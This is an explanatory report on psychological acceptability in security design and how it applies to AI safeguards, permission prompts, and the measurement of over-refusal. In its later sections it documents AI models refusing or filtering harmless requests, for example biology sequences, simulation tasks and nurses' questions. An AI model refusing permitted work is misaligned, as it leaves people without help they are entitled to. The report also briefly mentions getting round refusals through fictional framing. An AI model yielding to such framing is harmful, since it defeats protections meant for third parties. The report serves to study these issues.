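# Psychological acceptability of AI safeguards and why users circumvent them

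## What does psychological acceptability ask of a safeguard?

Psychological acceptability is a design principle in computer security. It requires a protection mechanism, such as a password or a setting that controls who can open a file, to be easy to use correctly and to fit users' own idea of what they are protecting. Otherwise they make mistakes with it or find a way around it. The principle dates from 1975, when it applied to large computers that many people shared.

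Companies that run AI systems now face a version of the same problem. They limit what a chatbot will answer, and they make software that acts on a person's behalf ask permission before doing something risky. Users who find these limits poorly suited to their needs can reword the request, move to another system, or click "allow" without reading. How often people do this, and how much of it better design could prevent, are empirical questions. What the principle requires is less settled than its name suggests, because computer scientists have interpreted it in more than one way.

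### Two demands and a stricter reading

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial on controlling who may read or change information in a shared computer, lists eight design principles. Most are technical, such as running each program with the fewest privileges it needs and checking every access. The last, psychological acceptability, concerns the user.

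Psychological acceptability has two requirements. The first is that the interface should be simple enough that "users routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". A file-sharing menu whose quickest option publishes the file to the whole world is easy to use, but it fails this requirement because it doesn't lead users to apply the protection correctly.

The other requirement is that the mechanism match what the user has in mind. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the more closely a user's "mental image of his protection goals" fits the tools the system gives him, the fewer mistakes he will make. Someone who thinks "only my team should see this" but has to express that as a string of permission codes will sometimes get it wrong, even if typing the codes takes two seconds.

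Saltzer had met this problem in Multics, a time-sharing system at MIT. In an early version, each folder carried a list of permissions that the system treated as an appendix to the list of every file inside. This was flexible, but a single change to the appendix could have a different effect on each file. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) reported "frequent mistakes and confusion". The designers switched to a simpler scheme that copied the folder's list into each new file. They gave up some flexibility so that users could foresee what a change would do.

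The 1975 wording is narrower than the principle's later reputation. It covers error but not people who understand a mechanism and deliberately bypass it. Saltzer (1973) described such people in a working draft of the Multics paper, where he wrote that earlier systems had supplied numerous examples of users who "ignored or bypassed protection mechanisms for the sake of convenience". He described no cases and gave no counts, and the sentence does not appear in the published paper, which keeps only the related point that if one administrator has to make too many of the decisions, people form habits that bypass him. The claim that inconvenient protection leads people to circumvent it therefore began as engineers' experience. Systematic evidence, much of it about passwords and encryption, came later.

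Matt Bishop (2003) gave a stricter definition in the *Design Principles* chapter of his textbook. It leaves out the mental image and requires that a security mechanism not make a resource "more difficult to access" than it would be without the mechanism. Almost nothing meets that standard, since even a short password takes time to type, so Bishop added that in practice people read the principle as allowing a "minimal and reasonable" burden. For example, he thought requiring a password for each file was tolerable on a mainframe but too much on an interactive system, where people open files far more often.

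In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) apply the principle to AI in roughly Bishop's sense. They argue that security should not add much difficulty, because people decline to adopt overly burdensome mechanisms or disable them. They present this as accepted wisdom and support it with an old joke that the first rule of computer security is not to own a computer. They propose that software work out the data-sharing rules so that users don't have to write them by hand.

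Bishop's definition makes sense for a mechanism that lets the right person in and keeps everyone else out. Access should be easy for that person, and any difficulty she has is a by-product that better engineering can reduce. But some mechanisms exist to withhold something from the person asking for it, and for those, the difficulty is the purpose. A medicine cabinet lock that opens as easily for a child as for a parent is broken rather than highly acceptable.

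Even an ordinary login screen gives up a little usability for security. Bishop noted that a failed login should not reveal whether the name or the password was wrong, because a stranger would then learn which accounts exist. The vaguer message is less helpful to an honest user who mistyped. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed for such cases by calling their principles "warnings" rather than absolute rules. They thought a design that violates a principle needs careful review, which may find that the problem is unimportant.

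Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, gave a gentler reading. He considered the mental image the core of the principle and preferred "least astonishment", a restatement that Saltzer and Frans Kaashoek published in 2009. Under this version, a mechanism should be understandable and fit into what people are doing. A safeguard that withholds something can meet this standard, since it can deny a request without astonishing the user. But the standard is rather low. Smith observed that passwords fail the 1975 principle yet no longer surprise anybody; users are merely resigned to them. Similarly, a person might predict exactly how a chatbot will refuse and still resent the refusal.

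### The safeguards on AI systems

In this report, a safeguard is any measure that limits what an AI system says or does. One kind is a trained refusal, which developers create by training the language model (the program that produces a chatbot's text) to decline certain requests. For example, if someone asks for a letter that will frighten a former partner into silence, the model declines and may offer to help write a civil one.

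A safety classifier is a separate automated system that labels requests, answers or actions as allowed or blocked. If a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, the classifier may flag the exchange and cut the chatbot off halfway through a useful answer. The company can reduce the disruption with a fallback, which sends the blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The user then gets an answer, though probably a less thorough one.

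These measures can stop too much or too little. Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a harmless request, as when a programmer asks how to "kill" a frozen process and gets a lecture about violence. The measures can also let something harmful through. A jailbreak occurs when a user causes this through the wording of a request, for instance by presenting it as a scene in a novel. Users can also leave the company's service for an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters (the numbers set during training). Anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a copy, and the developer cannot take it back.

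A general-purpose chatbot answers by default and looks for reasons to refuse. This reverses another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, which is to deny access by default and list what is permitted. They reasoned that a mistaken denial is noticed quickly, while a mistaken permission may go unnoticed. A chatbot could hardly follow this principle, since nobody can list every acceptable question in advance. Their argument also relies on somebody noticing a wrong denial and correcting it. An employee who cannot open a file will call the administrator, but a chatbot user who meets an over-refusal may just close the window, and the company may never learn of the mistake.

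Safeguards on an agent's actions work differently. An agent is an AI system that can use tools to run commands, edit files or send messages. Before it takes a consequential action, it may show the user a permission prompt, which is a request to approve or deny that one action. For example, an agent tidying a photo library might stop before deleting forty duplicates and wait for the owner to approve or deny the deletion.

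Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found such prompts in four of them. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex asked the user by default but also appeared to let an automated reviewer judge some actions. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permissions policy, and they found no way to grant it in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set any permissions for that browser.

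### Protected, guard and restrained

A permission prompt and a refusal are both safeguards, but they put the user in different positions, neither much like that of someone typing a password.

A password protects its owner. She wants strangers kept out of her account, so her aims match the mechanism's purpose. Saltzer and Schroeder mainly had this kind of user in mind when they wrote the principle. They referred to "his protection goals" and pictured someone who *applies* the mechanism.

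Saltzer and Schroeder knew that some users have to be restricted. In their opening example, an airline lets a reservation agent book seats but may not want him to print the full list of reservations. They also wrote that the biggest complication of shared computers is that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. But the reservation agent does not apply the rule that keeps the list from him. The system enforces it against him, and the acceptability principle offers little guidance on what he is owed when that happens.

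Zurko and Simon (1996), in *User-Centered Security*, found that very little research on user-friendly security had followed the 1975 paper, and that the field largely thought of security as "watching and restricting users". They traced part of this indifference to the field's military roots. Armed forces select and train people to follow procedures no matter how onerous, whereas the public that uses chatbots has had no such training.

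A permission prompt makes the user the guard between her files and the agent working for her. The phrase "routinely and automatically" is bad advice here, because a user who approves requests automatically provides no protection. A better precedent for the prompt is the "prescript", which Saltzer and Schroeder discuss much later in their paper. A prescript is a rule that someone must follow before access goes ahead, so that human judgment has a chance to intervene. Their examples include a one-day delay and a requirement that a second person attempt the same change, both of which are deliberately inconvenient.

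Suppose an agent that is freeing up disk space displays a deletion command and two buttons. Approval takes one click, about as small a burden as Bishop could want, but a user who cannot read the command has no basis for a decision. Now suppose the prompt states that 200 photographs from 2019 will be permanently deleted and that no backup exists, and the agent has not already worn down her attention with prompts about a dozen temporary files. This version may take her longer to answer, but it is more acceptable because it spares her the work of finding out what is at stake and leaves her the decision.

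A refusal restrains the user for someone else's sake. When a man asks a chatbot how to get into his partner's locked phone, the protection goal belongs to the partner, who is not in the conversation. No interface design will make the refusal give him what he came for, and under Bishop's literal definition the existence of the refusal is enough to make it fail.

Acceptability has to mean something more modest in his case. He should be able to tell that the chatbot declined rather than misunderstood him, and he should get at least a short reason. He should also still be able to get help that doesn't harm his partner, such as advice on how to raise whatever is worrying him. None of this guarantees that he will comply. He may accept the rule because he thinks it is fair and the company is entitled to set it, a belief called legitimacy. Or he may think the rule is absurd but give up because getting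 round it is too much trouble. Saltzer and Schroeder called that trouble the "work factor", meaning the effort needed to defeat a mechanism compared with the resources an attacker has. A safeguard could seem legitimate to users but be easy to get round, or the reverse.

A user's role depends on the safeguard, so one person can hold all of the roles in an afternoon. Michael and Roesner give the example of a company-wide rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule protects the traveller, but it fits badly if she books through a small specialist service or never wants her passport sent anywhere. She is the guard when the same agent asks her to approve a payment, and she is restrained when it declines to write a fake review of a rival's hotel for her.

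Refusals also pose a difficulty because the system often cannot tell who is asking. A woman who has forgotten the passcode to her own phone may type the same question as the man who wants to read his partner's messages. The safeguard does not need to restrain her, and Bishop's "minimal and reasonable" is a fair test of the burden on her. But the chatbot has only the question as evidence, so any obstacle it creates for him also burdens her.

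## Why do people work around protection?

When Zurko and Simon surveyed research on user-friendly security in 1996, they found only two published usability studies of secure systems since 1985. One team logged the error messages that users of a secure system saw and found that the pattern of errors stayed the same as users gained experience, which suggests that people don't simply get used to a bad design. Another group tested mock-ups of a security application on users, revised them, and met its usability target.

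Zurko and Simon built a prototype for writing access rules in terms closer to an organisation's own policies, but did not run a user study. They reported that it was still hard to tell which rules protected a given file. They also doubted that casual users could safely manage the keys in PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an email encryption program. Two researchers tested this three years later.

### Encryption and passwords

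PGP gives each user two linked keys. Anyone may have a copy of her public key and use it to encrypt messages to her, but only her private key can decrypt them. To write to a colleague in secret, you need the colleague's public key rather than your own.

Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, tested PGP 5.0 on twelve experienced email users, none of whom could explain the difference between the two kinds of key. Whitten and Tygar chose the program because its interface was good by ordinary standards, with clear buttons and icons. Each participant played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send five colleagues a signed and encrypted copy of a secret itinerary. The experimenter played the colleagues and replied by email when something went wrong.

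Only a third of the twelve participants completed the task. Seven at first encrypted the message with their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't open it. Another created a new pair of keys for each colleague. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them appeared to believe that the program had encrypted it.

These people made the kind of mistake that the 1975 principle describes, where the user's picture of the protection doesn't match how it works. They weren't trying to get around it. But Whitten and Tygar also counted security software as usable only if people were comfortable enough with it to keep using it, and they thought many of their participants would have dropped PGP outside the laboratory. Their reason, which applies well beyond encryption, was that security is usually a secondary goal. People want to send an email, and if the protection is too annoying, they may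 send it unprotected.

A later test of Mailvelope, a more modern program for encrypting webmail, found similar problems. BuzzFeed News reported that of the nine pairs of participants who failed, only one exchanged public keys. One participant said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called." A statement about what someone would have done is weaker evidence than a record of someone doing it, but this one is easy to believe because a phone call would have got the message across.

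Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, studied people who had worked around their protection. The cost of resetting passwords at a technology company prompted the research. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half from that company and the rest from organisations around the world, and interviewed 30 people at the company and a construction firm.

Employees who had to change their passwords often wrote them down or used a series such as "name1", "name2", "name3". Half of the questionnaire respondents admitted writing passwords down. According to a footnote, the other half left the question blank, so the true rate is unknown.

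Besides the effort passwords took, employees cared whether the rules suited the work or information being protected. The technology company insisted on individual passwords for work that people did in teams, and staff thought shared ones would suit them better. At the construction firm, a department wanted group passwords for personal information such as email, and staff emphatically rejected them. A rule about password length or strength would not have solved either problem.

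Adams and Sasse argued that people who have to circumvent one security mechanism come to think less of the others and take less care with them. In their account, a security department that sees passwords on sticky notes concludes that staff are careless and brings in stricter rules, which take even more effort to follow. This is plausible, but it rests mainly on employees' reports of their own behaviour. Adams and Sasse did not test it by relaxing the rules for one group and comparing that group with another.

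### A limited budget for rules

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their reasons centred on the benefits and drawbacks to them personally, including drawbacks they expected but had not yet experienced. Employees will put up with a certain amount of effort for security, called the compliance budget, and comply less once the demands on them exceed it.

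If all security rules draw on the same budget of effort, the burden of a new rule depends on the rules already in force. An employee might willingly encrypt a memory stick if that were all anyone asked of her, but skip it after a password change and two lockouts that morning. The rule she skips may not be the least important one. Beautement and colleagues therefore advised organisations to use the budget where compliance matters most.

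Adams and Sasse had already found that users wasted some of their effort on security. Many interviewees thought a login name was a second password that they had to memorise and keep secret. In response, the technology company decided to introduce a single login for people with many passwords, which would reduce the effort without losing any protection the login names had provided.

The word "budget" suggests more precision than the evidence supports. Seventeen interviews can show that people think about security in this way, but not how large the budget is or whether it recovers from one day to the next. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews about why 126 employees didn't comply, also found that people saw security as conflicting with productive work. That group is much larger, but the evidence still comes from interviews, and people explaining why they broke a rule have an obvious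 reason to blame the rule.

People who reach their limit do not necessarily stop caring about security. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a research review, links the burden of compliance to "shadow security", the protective habits employees devise when the official ones get in the way. The numbered passwords are a modest example, because the employees who used them were trying to meet the rule even though they broke its spirit.

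### When ignoring advice makes sense

The compliance budget doesn't settle whether ignoring a rule is a mistake, but Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that it often isn't. Following security advice takes everyone effort every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. The total harm from an attack therefore limits how much effort is worth putting into preventing it.

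His main example was phishing, in which a criminal sets up a fake website to steal passwords. The standard advice was to inspect web addresses for signs of a fake. Herley estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year, and supposed that each victim spent 10 hours sorting out the mess. The average loss per user is then

0.0037 × 10 × 60 = 2.22 minutes a year.

If reading addresses takes a minute a day, following the advice takes each user 365 minutes a year. That is 164 times as long as the advice would save the average user, even if it stopped every attack. Herley valued time at $14.50 an hour, twice the American minimum wage, so an hour from each of the 180 million American adults online was worth $2.6 billion. At that rate, victims' clean-up time cost $96 million a year, and following the advice would cost $15.9 billion.

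Users lost too little money to phishing to justify much effort to avoid it. Herley estimated direct phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, and banks appeared to refund almost all of it. More common attacks don't justify much effort either. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours, then any advice that takes every user more than about one second a day wastes more time than the attack does.

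The 10 hours and the minute a day are both assumptions. Changing the 10 hours would hardly affect the result, because a victim would have to lose more than 1,600 hours for the advice to break even. The minute a day matters more. A user who checks the address only when a site asks for her bank password might spend ten seconds a week on it, or nearly nine minutes a year. That is still about four times the 2.22 minutes, but the check would break even if it always worked and each victim would otherwise also have an unrefunded loss of a little over $400. Herley's case is strong against advice to be vigilant all the time, but much weaker against advice to make a quick check at a risky moment.

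Measuring a safeguard's benefit by the harm that people currently suffer can also mislead, because a small number of victims can mean either that the safeguard is unnecessary or that it is working. Herley looked at the warnings that browsers show when a website's certificate, the file that proves its identity, is faulty. He could find no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone, since nearly all of them came from legitimate sites with an expired or mismatched certificate. But he also observed that criminals didn't use certificates because they wanted to avoid triggering the warning. If browsers dropped the warnings, criminals might change their methods.

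Herley accepted that most security advice has some benefit, but complained that the people who give it don't count the time users spend following it. He wanted them to estimate how many people an attack actually harms, drop advice that no longer helps, and aim the rest at those most at risk.

### A simple model of leaving

Both explanations treat a workaround as a comparison of costs, and a short formula can apply the same comparison to an AI service. Suppose a user brings *n* tasks a month to a chatbot. It wrongly blocks a fraction *p* of them, and each false block costs her *d* minutes of rewording the request or doing the job by hand. She could move to an alternative that never blocks her. Setting it up would take *K* minutes, once, and because it is a weaker model she would lose *q* minutes on each task. Over the first month, she saves time by leaving if

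*n·p·d* > *K* + *n·q*.

In a hypothetical example, a user has 200 tasks a month and loses 10 minutes to each false block. The alternative takes 40 minutes to set up, and its lower quality adds 0.2 minutes to each task. Switching therefore takes 40 + (200 × 0.2) = 80 minutes of her time in the first month.

| False-block rate | Cost of staying | Cost of leaving | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
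| 5% | 100 minutes | 80 minutes | She leaves |
| 1% | 20 minutes | 80 minutes | She stays |

At a rate of 4%, she loses as much time by staying as by moving. But she only has to set up the alternative once, so a user who looks further ahead would move at a lower rate. At 3%, she loses 60 minutes a month by staying and would lose 40 a month after moving, so she would recover the set-up time in two months. Below 2%, she would never recover it, because the alternative's lower quality would take more of her time than the blocks do.

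Heavy users have more reason to leave than light ones. At a 5% rate, moving saves 0.3 minutes a task, so it takes about 134 tasks to make up for the 40 minutes of setup. Someone with 50 tasks a month might complain but stay for a while.

The company can also keep her without blocking less. If a clearer explanation or a quick way to correct the mistake halved the time she loses to each block to 5 minutes, she would lose only 50 minutes a month at a 5% rate, and she would stay.

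The formula assumes that she has to choose one service or the other, but she could keep the chatbot and use the weaker model only for blocked tasks. Even at a 1% false-block rate, this starts to save her time in the third month. By then she would have lost 60 minutes to false blocks, compared with about 41 for setting up and using the second tool, ignoring the time it takes to notice a block and switch. So a rate low enough to keep her as a customer may still be high enough that she sometimes works around the safeguard.

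The model leaves out a good deal. *Individual and Contextual Variables of Cyber Security Behaviour* (2024) describes one approach to compliance that relies on sanctions and fear, and another that focuses on people's attitudes, beliefs and norms. Sanctions would be easy to add as another reason not to leave. In the 5% example, leaving saves her only 20 minutes, so she would stay if the risk of being punished by her employer mattered more to her than that time. A person using a chatbot at home has less to fear, although the chatbot company could close her account.

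Other motives are harder to measure in time. A user may stay with a service out of habit long after it has stopped being worth using, or fail to return once it has improved. A curious user may try to get past a filter that has never blocked anything she needed, just to see whether she can. A user who believes in the rule may tolerate blocks that would drive someone else away.

### Losses that users don't see

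People can sensibly weigh the effort of protection against the losses it prevents and still make a bad decision, because they misjudge the losses. Adams and Sasse found many examples. One employee thought his wife's maiden name would make a good password because a stranger was unlikely to guess it, apparently unaware that password-cracking software can run through lists of names. A manager didn't think hacking was a problem because he had never seen any. Employees often considered customer databases and financial data less sensitive than personnel files.

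Herley replies that experts misjudge the losses too, because they talk about the worst case when users care about the average one. For an attack that hits 0.37% of people a year, the worst case is about 270 times the average. This is a good answer for losses that are fairly common and recoverable. Users hear about these losses from friends and colleagues, so their rough sense of the risk may be better than the expert's warning.

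Experience is a poor guide to rare disasters. In an invented example, an attack hits one user in 100,000 each year, and each victim loses 10,000 hours of work. The average loss is six minutes per user a year, nearly three times that in Herley's phishing example. Yet a company with 1,000 employees would see such an attack only about once a century, so its staff could not learn the risk from experience. Whitten and Tygar pointed out that even a victim may not know of her loss, because once a secret has been exposed, nobody can be sure that an attacker hasn't read it. They added that an attacker may need only one error to break into a networked computer. If that computer holds other people's files, the harm extends to them.

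Adams and Sasse thought organisations should teach people about the dangers. At the construction firm, where security was poor and the threats were plain to see, employees took exemplary care of their own passwords. Herley thought the security profession was what needed educating. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Herley would expect people to respond to a real and visible threat. We can't tell from one firm's experience whether a lecture about an invisible threat would have the same effect.

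Teaching people about their own risks does little when someone else bears the loss. One of Adams and Sasse's interviewees understood the risk of certain transactions and used other people's passwords for them so that, if anything went wrong, "they get it in the neck, not you".

Herley's arithmetic applies both to why customers ignore advice to read web addresses and to whether that advice is worthwhile for society. A customer whose bank refunds her losses has little reason to follow it. Whether it is worthwhile for society depends on everyone's losses, including the bank's. Herley could answer both questions the same way because phishing losses were small compared with the cost of the advice, no matter who bore them.

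AI refusals often protect someone other than the user, so a user may have reason to leave even when the refusal is right. A man who wants to read his partner's messages gains nothing from obeying the refusal, so the leave-or-stay formula predicts that he will go elsewhere once that becomes easier. His leaving is not evidence that the chatbot should have helped him. Judging the safeguard requires comparing the time lost by everyone it wrongly blocks with the harm it prevents to others. Any harm that people like him go on to do with another tool does not count as prevented.

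## How is over-refusal measured?

To weigh the time a safeguard wastes against the harm it prevents, evaluators measure its over-refusal rate (the share of harmless requests it blocks) and its miss rate (the share of harmful requests it answers). Both are needed because a chatbot could get a miss rate of zero by refusing every request, or an over-refusal rate of zero by answering every one.

### Moving the threshold

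A safety classifier typically scores each request by how harmful it looks, and blocks the request if the score reaches a threshold the company has chosen. The table gives invented scores for ten requests, five of them harmful, and the result at two thresholds.

| Request | Harmful? | Score | Threshold 50 | Threshold 75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A recipe for bread | No | 3 | Answers | Answers |
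| How to kill a frozen program | No | 30 | Answers | Answers |
| A murder scene for a novel | No | 45 | Answers | Answers |
| A letter to frighten a former partner | Yes | 52 | Blocks | Answers |
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix | No | 55 | Blocks | Answers |
| How to read a partner's messages in secret | Yes | 65 | Blocks | Answers |
| A nurse's question about fatal overdoses | No | 72 | Blocks | Answers |
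| A fake email from a bank | Yes | 80 | Blocks | Blocks |
| A program that locks a hospital's files for ransom | Yes | 90 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Instructions for making nerve gas | Yes | 97 | Blocks | Blocks |

With the threshold at 50, the classifier blocks every harmful request and two of the five harmless ones, so its miss rate is zero and its over-refusal rate is 40%. At 75, the miss rate is 40% and the over-refusal rate is zero. At 60, both are 20%. No threshold sorts all ten requests correctly, because the nurse's question scores higher than the threatening letter.

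Youden's J, a statistic that combines the two rates, is the share of harmful requests blocked minus the share of harmless requests blocked. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that blocks at random scores 0. In this example, J is 0.6 at all three thresholds. Moving the threshold changes who is hurt by the classifier's mistakes. To reduce the mistakes, the company needs a classifier that gives the nurse's request a lower score.

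The best threshold depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does and how many of the people asking are malicious. A company that fears severe harm may accept more false blocks, as Anthropic did when it chose a "wider safety margin" for the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5.1.

Trained refusals have no threshold to adjust, but more safety training can have a similar effect to lowering one. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to refuse harmful prompts and found that the models also refused harmless prompts with similar wording more often. Anthropic reported that, on cybersecurity tests in its coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

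### Are the test prompts harmless?

An over-refusal test needs requests that are harmless but look harmful. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 hand-written examples, including "How can I kill a Python process?" It also has 200 harmful prompts to show whether a model with few false refusals is just answering everything. OR-Bench, from 2024, has 80,000 harmless prompts. To reach that number, its designers had a language model rewrite harmful prompts into supposedly harmless versions. OR-Bench also has a "hard" subset of roughly 1,000 prompts that at least three models refused.

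In *ORFUZZ*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked whether people agree that the prompts used to measure over-refusal are harmless. They had five small models respond to a random tenth of the prompts from XSTest, the OR-Bench hard set and two other collections. Twenty volunteers then judged whether each request was harmful and whether the model had refused it. A response counted as an over-refusal if most volunteers thought the request was harmless and the model had refused it.

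The volunteers generally accepted the XSTest prompts as harmless, but for about half of the OR-Bench prompts, a majority judged the prompt harmful. Nearly all objected to a question about how to express controversial opinions online "while avoiding detection". They split almost evenly on about a third of the OR-Bench prompts. For example, half objected to a request for help making a convincing replica of a university degree as a prop, because some suspected fraud.

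A high refusal rate on the OR-Bench hard set is therefore weak evidence of over-refusal. Most of these volunteers would have wanted many of the refusals, and a model could score better just by being permissive. XSTest has the opposite weakness, since three of the five models over-refused none of the sampled prompts, although the sample was only about 25 prompts, a tenth of XSTest's harmless set.

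Zhang and colleagues responded with a program, ORFuzz, that searches for harmless prompts a particular model will refuse. It starts from known examples and alters them, for instance by replacing "end" with "kill" or by setting a question about making a cup in a jail. A second model, trained on the volunteers' judgements, estimates whether people would find the new prompt harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The program then builds on the alterations that work best. About 7% of the prompts it generated counted as over-refusals, more than double the rate for the other methods tested.

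They collected 1,855 of the successful prompts into a new test, on which ten models had an average over-refusal rate of 63.56%. The prompts are in the test because models refused them, so this rate gives almost no indication of how often models refuse ordinary questions. The test is still useful for comparing models or finding faults to fix.

### What current models refuse

XSTest no longer distinguishes between the leading models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran ten public test sets on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused between one and seven of 250 XSTest prompts (0.4% to 2.8%). FalseReject, a set from 2025, still distinguishes between them, with refusal rates from 15.2% to 45.2%. It is unclear whether its prompts would pass the kind of check that the volunteers gave OR-Bench.

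On the OR-Bench hard set, a filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2%. A test that counted only the model's own refusals would therefore miss almost three-quarters of the total. Jordan also gave each model the refused prompts four more times, and each model refused between 9 and 144 of them on some attempts but answered them on others. A test that asks each question once will misjudge some of these.

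The measured refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design questions and sorted the responses into five levels, from full compliance to a direct refusal or no useful response. About 30% of the responses were refusals, and another 16% were partial answers that left out something substantial. Counting both gives 46%. A partial answer may be as useless as a refusal to a researcher who needed the missing part, but many tests would count it as help.

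### Wording and identity

A model can refuse one version of a question and answer another that means the same thing. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much refusal depends on the kind of person the prompt mentions. They gave 16 models three classification tasks in nine wordings, and asked how each of 15 kinds of person, such as "a Black person" or "a woman", would label a text.

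The models refused 14.7% of the time on average when asked to rate how offensive a text was, compared with 1.4% when asked whether one sentence follows from another. Across all tasks, they refused most often when the prompt mentioned a Black person (14.7%) or a White person (12.3%), and least often when it mentioned an able-bodied person (4.2%). The high figure for White people suggests that mentioning race, whichever race it was, triggered many of the refusals. Wording also affected how often models refused. Llama 3 8B refused 55% of the offensiveness prompts when it could answer at length, compared with 23% across all wordings.

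These figures have two limitations besides the artificial task. The prompts asked the model to predict a specified person's opinion, so the figures do not show that a chatbot refuses Black users more often than others. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also counted any response that began with certain phrases, including "no," as a refusal, so they may have counted some direct answers to yes-or-no questions.

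The models are also old, small and medium-sized open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. The choice of model affected refusals more than any other factor. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and the later Llama 3.2 3B only 0.1%. Google's Gemma 2 models, however, refused more than their predecessors. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues concluded that earlier work had probably overestimated the effect of identity by testing too few models and tasks.

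Sensitivity to wording has lasted longer, at least in some models. Weidener and colleagues tried four versions of the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, on 36 of their protein-design questions. Refusal rates changed by 27 to 87 percentage points for three non-Anthropic models, but by at most 6.7 points for two Anthropic models. The Anthropic models probably changed less because their refusals came mostly from a separate filter that the system prompt did not affect.

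### Training a model to tell them apart

Lu and colleagues' explanation for over-refusal is that refusing one prompt teaches a model to refuse others that it processes in a similar way. They write the effect of one training step as

Δ*P*(refuse *x′*) ∝ *K*(*x′*, *x*),

where *x* is the harmful prompt in the training data, *x′* is some other prompt, and *K* measures how strongly training on *x* changes the model's response to *x′*. They found that *K* was high between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes. To a small model, "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" is close to a question about "terminating" people the user dislikes. Ordinary safety training did little to separate the two.

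Their remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before the usual safety training. This stage trains the model on 250 harmless lookalikes and 500 harmful prompts to push its internal representations of the two groups apart. The safety training then uses 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Because the lookalikes are now further from the harmful prompts, the model should learn to refuse fewer of them. In the table of invented scores, this method aims to lower the nurse's score without changing the threshold.

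Lu and colleagues compared the result with the same safety training without the extra stage:

| Model | OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful prompts with an unsafe answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% → 17% | 28% → 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 29% | 5% → 6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 41% → 15% | 7% → 9% |

For the two larger models, over-refusal fell by more than half and the miss rate rose by one or two percentage points. The extra data alone does not explain the drop in over-refusal, because Qwen2.5-7B still refused 47% of the OR-Bench prompts after ordinary safety training with the harmless lookalikes added.

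The lookalikes in the extra stage came from XSTest, so the drop in refusals on that test (from 34% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B) is weak evidence of a general improvement. OR-Bench was new to the models, but if people consider half of its hard prompts harmful, some of the additional answers may be unwelcome. For the two larger models, a judge model also slightly preferred the answers given without the extra stage. A method that works on models of up to 8 billion parameters may not work on the far larger ones that companies sell.

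Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a model to work through ambiguous requests before deciding how to respond. They rewarded it separately for exploring harmful interpretations of a request in its reasoning and for giving a safe final answer. Their small model scored 0.930 on a measure that combines safety with willingness to answer, compared with 0.892 for training that rewarded only the final answer.

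### Low averages and blocked professions

A company can have a very low over-refusal rate and still be nearly useless to some of its customers. Suppose 1% of the harmless requests to a chatbot come from security engineers and it blocks 40% of those, while it blocks 0.05% of everything else. The overall rate is

(0.01 × 40%) + (0.99 × 0.05%) ≈ 0.45%.

Fewer than one in 200 harmless requests fail overall, which would look excellent in a report, but two in five of the engineers' harmless requests fail. The hypothetical user with 200 tasks a month would already be better off leaving at a failure rate of one in 20.

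Published averages hide the clustering of refusals in particular topics. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's own test results, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, but the refusals were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Someone who researches trafficking for a charity would learn little from that average about how often the model would refuse their requests.

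Results for a single newer model vary even more. Anthropic described Opus 5 as having "among the lowest over-refusal rates" of recent models on benign requests. Opus 5 refused none of the 1,490 requests in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test on laboratory procedures in biology. But it refused 64% of the items in *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate an environment in text, always because a filter flagged cybersecurity content. The later Opus 5.5 refused 41%. *GlobeBench* does not measure over-refusal, so a few of those blocks may have been justified, but only four models had such refusals, all of them Anthropic's.

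Even a single field, such as biology, can be too broad a category for measuring over-refusal. Opus 5 had no trouble with the laboratory test, but when *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences for danger, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to examine 37 of 100 harmless sequences and Opus 4.8 declined 18. Both declined even more of the stand-ins for toxins, which was also a failure because the task was to catch them. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that three other models had all correctly answered 83% of the medical exam questions that Fable 5 got wrong or refused.

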